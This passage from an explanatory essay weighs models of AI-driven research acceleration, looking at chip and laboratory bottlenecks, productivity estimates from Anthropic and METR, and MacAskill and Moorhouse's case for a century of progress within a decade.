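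Forecasters have to choose a value for ρ. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which updates the model used for AI 2027, sets it at about −0.155. It allows for unlimited programming labour to speed up research by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 200.

Even without a ceiling, a shortage of chips could prevent runaway improvement. A self-sustaining loop needs software efficiency to more than double each time research effort doubles, and several of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are slightly above that threshold. But if computing power makes up two-thirds of the effort and its supply is fixed, the effective return falls to a third, well below the threshold. This reduction doesn't occur if Davidson is right that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run the extra experiments.

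Experience at Anthropic suggests how much progress is lost between faster researchers and faster research. The company reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, which makes each researcher about 2.8 times as productive. Using a rule in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, he gets:

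2.83^0.55 = 1.77

An eightfold increase in code therefore makes research less than twice as fast. Kwa's central estimate of the gain per researcher is a little lower, about 2.5, because some of the extra code is wordy or barely useful.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves itself fast enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, whose score had risen by 16 points since early 2025. That comes to 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the gain per point seems to be increasing, so it may reach 15% before long.

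### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most detailed case that physical bottlenecks will slow progress without preventing an explosion. They estimate that the amount of research AI can do is growing about 25-fold a year, with more efficient models multiplying it by ten and more chips by another 2.5, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. They start their projection at the point when AI does as much research as people, which they expect within two decades. In the conservative version, training runs stop growing and other trends slow, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or ten million-fold over the following decade. In the aggressive version, it grows a hundred trillion-fold over that decade.

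They then work out how much growth would produce a century's progress in ten years. Because of the parallelisation penalty, making progress ten times faster takes about 21.5 times as much research. Ideas also get harder to find ten times sooner, so effort has to grow by 40% a year to keep up the pace:

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten to allow for experiments and equipment. The resulting target of 10,000 is a thousandth of the ten million-fold growth in their conservative projection. At one point they describe that projection as ten billion-fold, but their own table gives ten million, and the argument works with the smaller number.

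The allowance for the physical world is more doubtful. It is based on a formula in which thinking contributes 70% of research and physical resources 30%, which is equivalent to setting ρ at 0. A tenfold allowance is then about right, since the exact requirement is a roughly 7,400-fold rise. But with ρ at 0 there is no ceiling, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. The table below keeps their conservative projection and the 70–30 split, and changes only ρ and the growth of physical resources. The sixteenfold growth matches their example of factories that build factories.

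| Role of physical resources | Years of progress in a decade, resources fixed | Years of progress in a decade, resources grow sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 300 | over 300 |
| ρ = 0 | about 170 | about 190 |
| ρ = −0.2 | about 70 | about 110 |
| ρ = −0.4 | about 40 | about 70 |

A century of progress in a decade is therefore plausible, but it depends on physical resources being easy to replace or quick to expand. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a similar difficulty in a footnote. If researchers do the most divisible work first, the benefit of extra effort may grow only with the logarithm of that effort. Ten million times the effort would then make progress 13 times faster at the end of the decade, but only about seven times faster on average, even if ideas never got harder to find.

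They give several reasons to expect the century anyway. AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the best experiments and analysing the results, and could get more out of existing data. Each experiment would become more valuable, so companies would pay for more laboratories and equipment. Sufficiently accurate simulations could also replace some physical tests.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that average progress doesn't depend on the slowest field, so a century's worth of progress could come from fields that need few experiments, even if medicine made none. That is true of the average, but a patient waiting for a new drug would gain little from a century of progress in mathematics. The economic gain is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that formal research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American output per worker since 1988. About half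 came from giving workers more machines, buildings and other equipment, all of which had to be physically built.
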